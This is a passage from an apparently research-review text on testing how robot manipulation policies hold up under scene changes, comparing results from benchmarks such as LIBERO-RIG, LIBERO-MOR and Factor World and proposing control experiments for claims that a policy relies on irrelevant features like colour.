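The measure does not explain everything, however. In the Factor World simulation, table texture, table position, object texture and camera position were relatively hard, and these four factors form six pairs. Only five of all 21 pairs differed by more than 6% from the harder factor alone, and two of those five involved distractors, so at least three of the six hard pairs hardly compounded. One reason could be that two changes often make the policy fail in the same episodes. But if the policies had trained on 100 environments, where no single change lowered success by as much as 10 points,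 the effect of a second change would also have been small.

Training data and model type may also contribute. Only the policies in Factor World had trained on varied scenes. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes harmed OpenVLA-OFT more than they would have if their effects were independent. Part of the loss in THE COLOSSEUM's combined test also comes from harder tasks.

### A conflict over the arm's own readings

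LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR use the same tasks and some of the same models, but they give different results when the arm's reported position is wrong. In LIBERO-RIG, $\pi_{0.5}$ had a success rate of 96.8% with errors of up to 50 millimetres, compared with 96.9% without them. In LIBERO-MOR, its success rate fell from 97% without errors to 68.5% at 10 millimetres, 48% at 30 and 31% at 50. LIBERO-MOR also used larger rotation errors (up to 15 degrees, compared with up to 8 in LIBERO-RIG), but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

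A control in LIBERO-RIG suggests another explanation. OpenVLA-OFT was unaffected when Cui and colleagues gave the errors only to the policy, but when they put the same errors into the controller that moves the arm, errors of only 20 millimetres cut its success on the Spatial suite from 96% to 47%. The results would be easier to reconcile if the errors in LIBERO-MOR had also reached the controller, but Chen and colleagues describe them as changes to the policy's input. Differences between model versions could also explain the disagreement. Until someone runs both tests with the same code and models, neither result can settle how much these policies rely on the camera rather than on position readings.

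### Controls for a claim about an irrelevant feature

A policy may fail when the block has a new colour for reasons other than relying on colour. Three controls would help to rule these out.

| Control | Result that supports the claim | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a familiar pairing of colour and task | The robot does the task that went with the colour in training | A general reaction to unfamiliar images |
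| Train another policy on the changed scenes | It does about as well there as the first policy did in the original scenes | A harder task |
| Change a relevant factor by a similar amount | The first policy adjusts | A policy that fails after any change or replays a fixed movement |

For the swap, researchers have to record what the robot did as well as whether it succeeded. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend a checklist of yes-or-no questions for every trial. One of their policies served a pancake in only 4 of 23 trials but flipped it in all 23, so its problem was picking the pancake up afterwards. Asking which object the arm approached would also reveal a shortcut.

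A swap is also informative when the training data contains both versions. In a stacking task in SimplerEnv, Jiang and colleagues asked for the yellow block on the green one instead of green on yellow. Both orders were about equally common in training, so unfamiliarity cannot explain a drop in success. The success rates of the two weakest of the four models fell more with this change than with the other two changes. This shows that those two models did not reliably follow the colours in the instruction, even though the task depends on them.

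LIBERO-RIG offers a partial example of the second control. OFT-Plus, the further-trained OpenVLA-OFT from LIBERO-Plus, succeeded in 78.7% of episodes with the camera in a new position, compared with 59.0% for the original model. Much of the original model's loss was therefore due to its training, not to views that made the task impossible. On faults that leave the images unchanged, the two models differed by about a percentage point or less. Cui and colleagues also checked that at least one model, or a controller that knew the fault, had solved each condition. This check takes less work than retraining, but it shows only that the task is still possible, and the task may have become harder.

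The third control requires comparing a change of colour with a change of position, which have no common unit. One solution is to match them by difficulty, measured by how often policies trained on each kind of change succeed. Suppose these policies succeed 85% of the time both with new colours and with blocks moved by 5 centimetres. If the original policy then scores 40% with new colours and 80% with moved blocks, its weakness is specific to colour. If it scores 40% on both, the result is little evidence of a weakness specific to colour.

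All of these comparisons assume that nothing else changed between the tests. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all 8 trials from the same arrangements. If they had also introduced a new tablecloth that day, they might have attributed the failures to it. They recommend alternating between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running, and the same procedure would work for original and changed scenes.

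The experiment by Xing and colleagues with the tissue bag and the snack bag nearly meets these requirements. They swapped the cameras and recorded which task the robot attempted. The robot succeeded far more often after training on a third object filmed from both sides, so the swapped views did not make the tasks too hard. Moving the plate a few centimetres while keeping the original cameras would add the third control.
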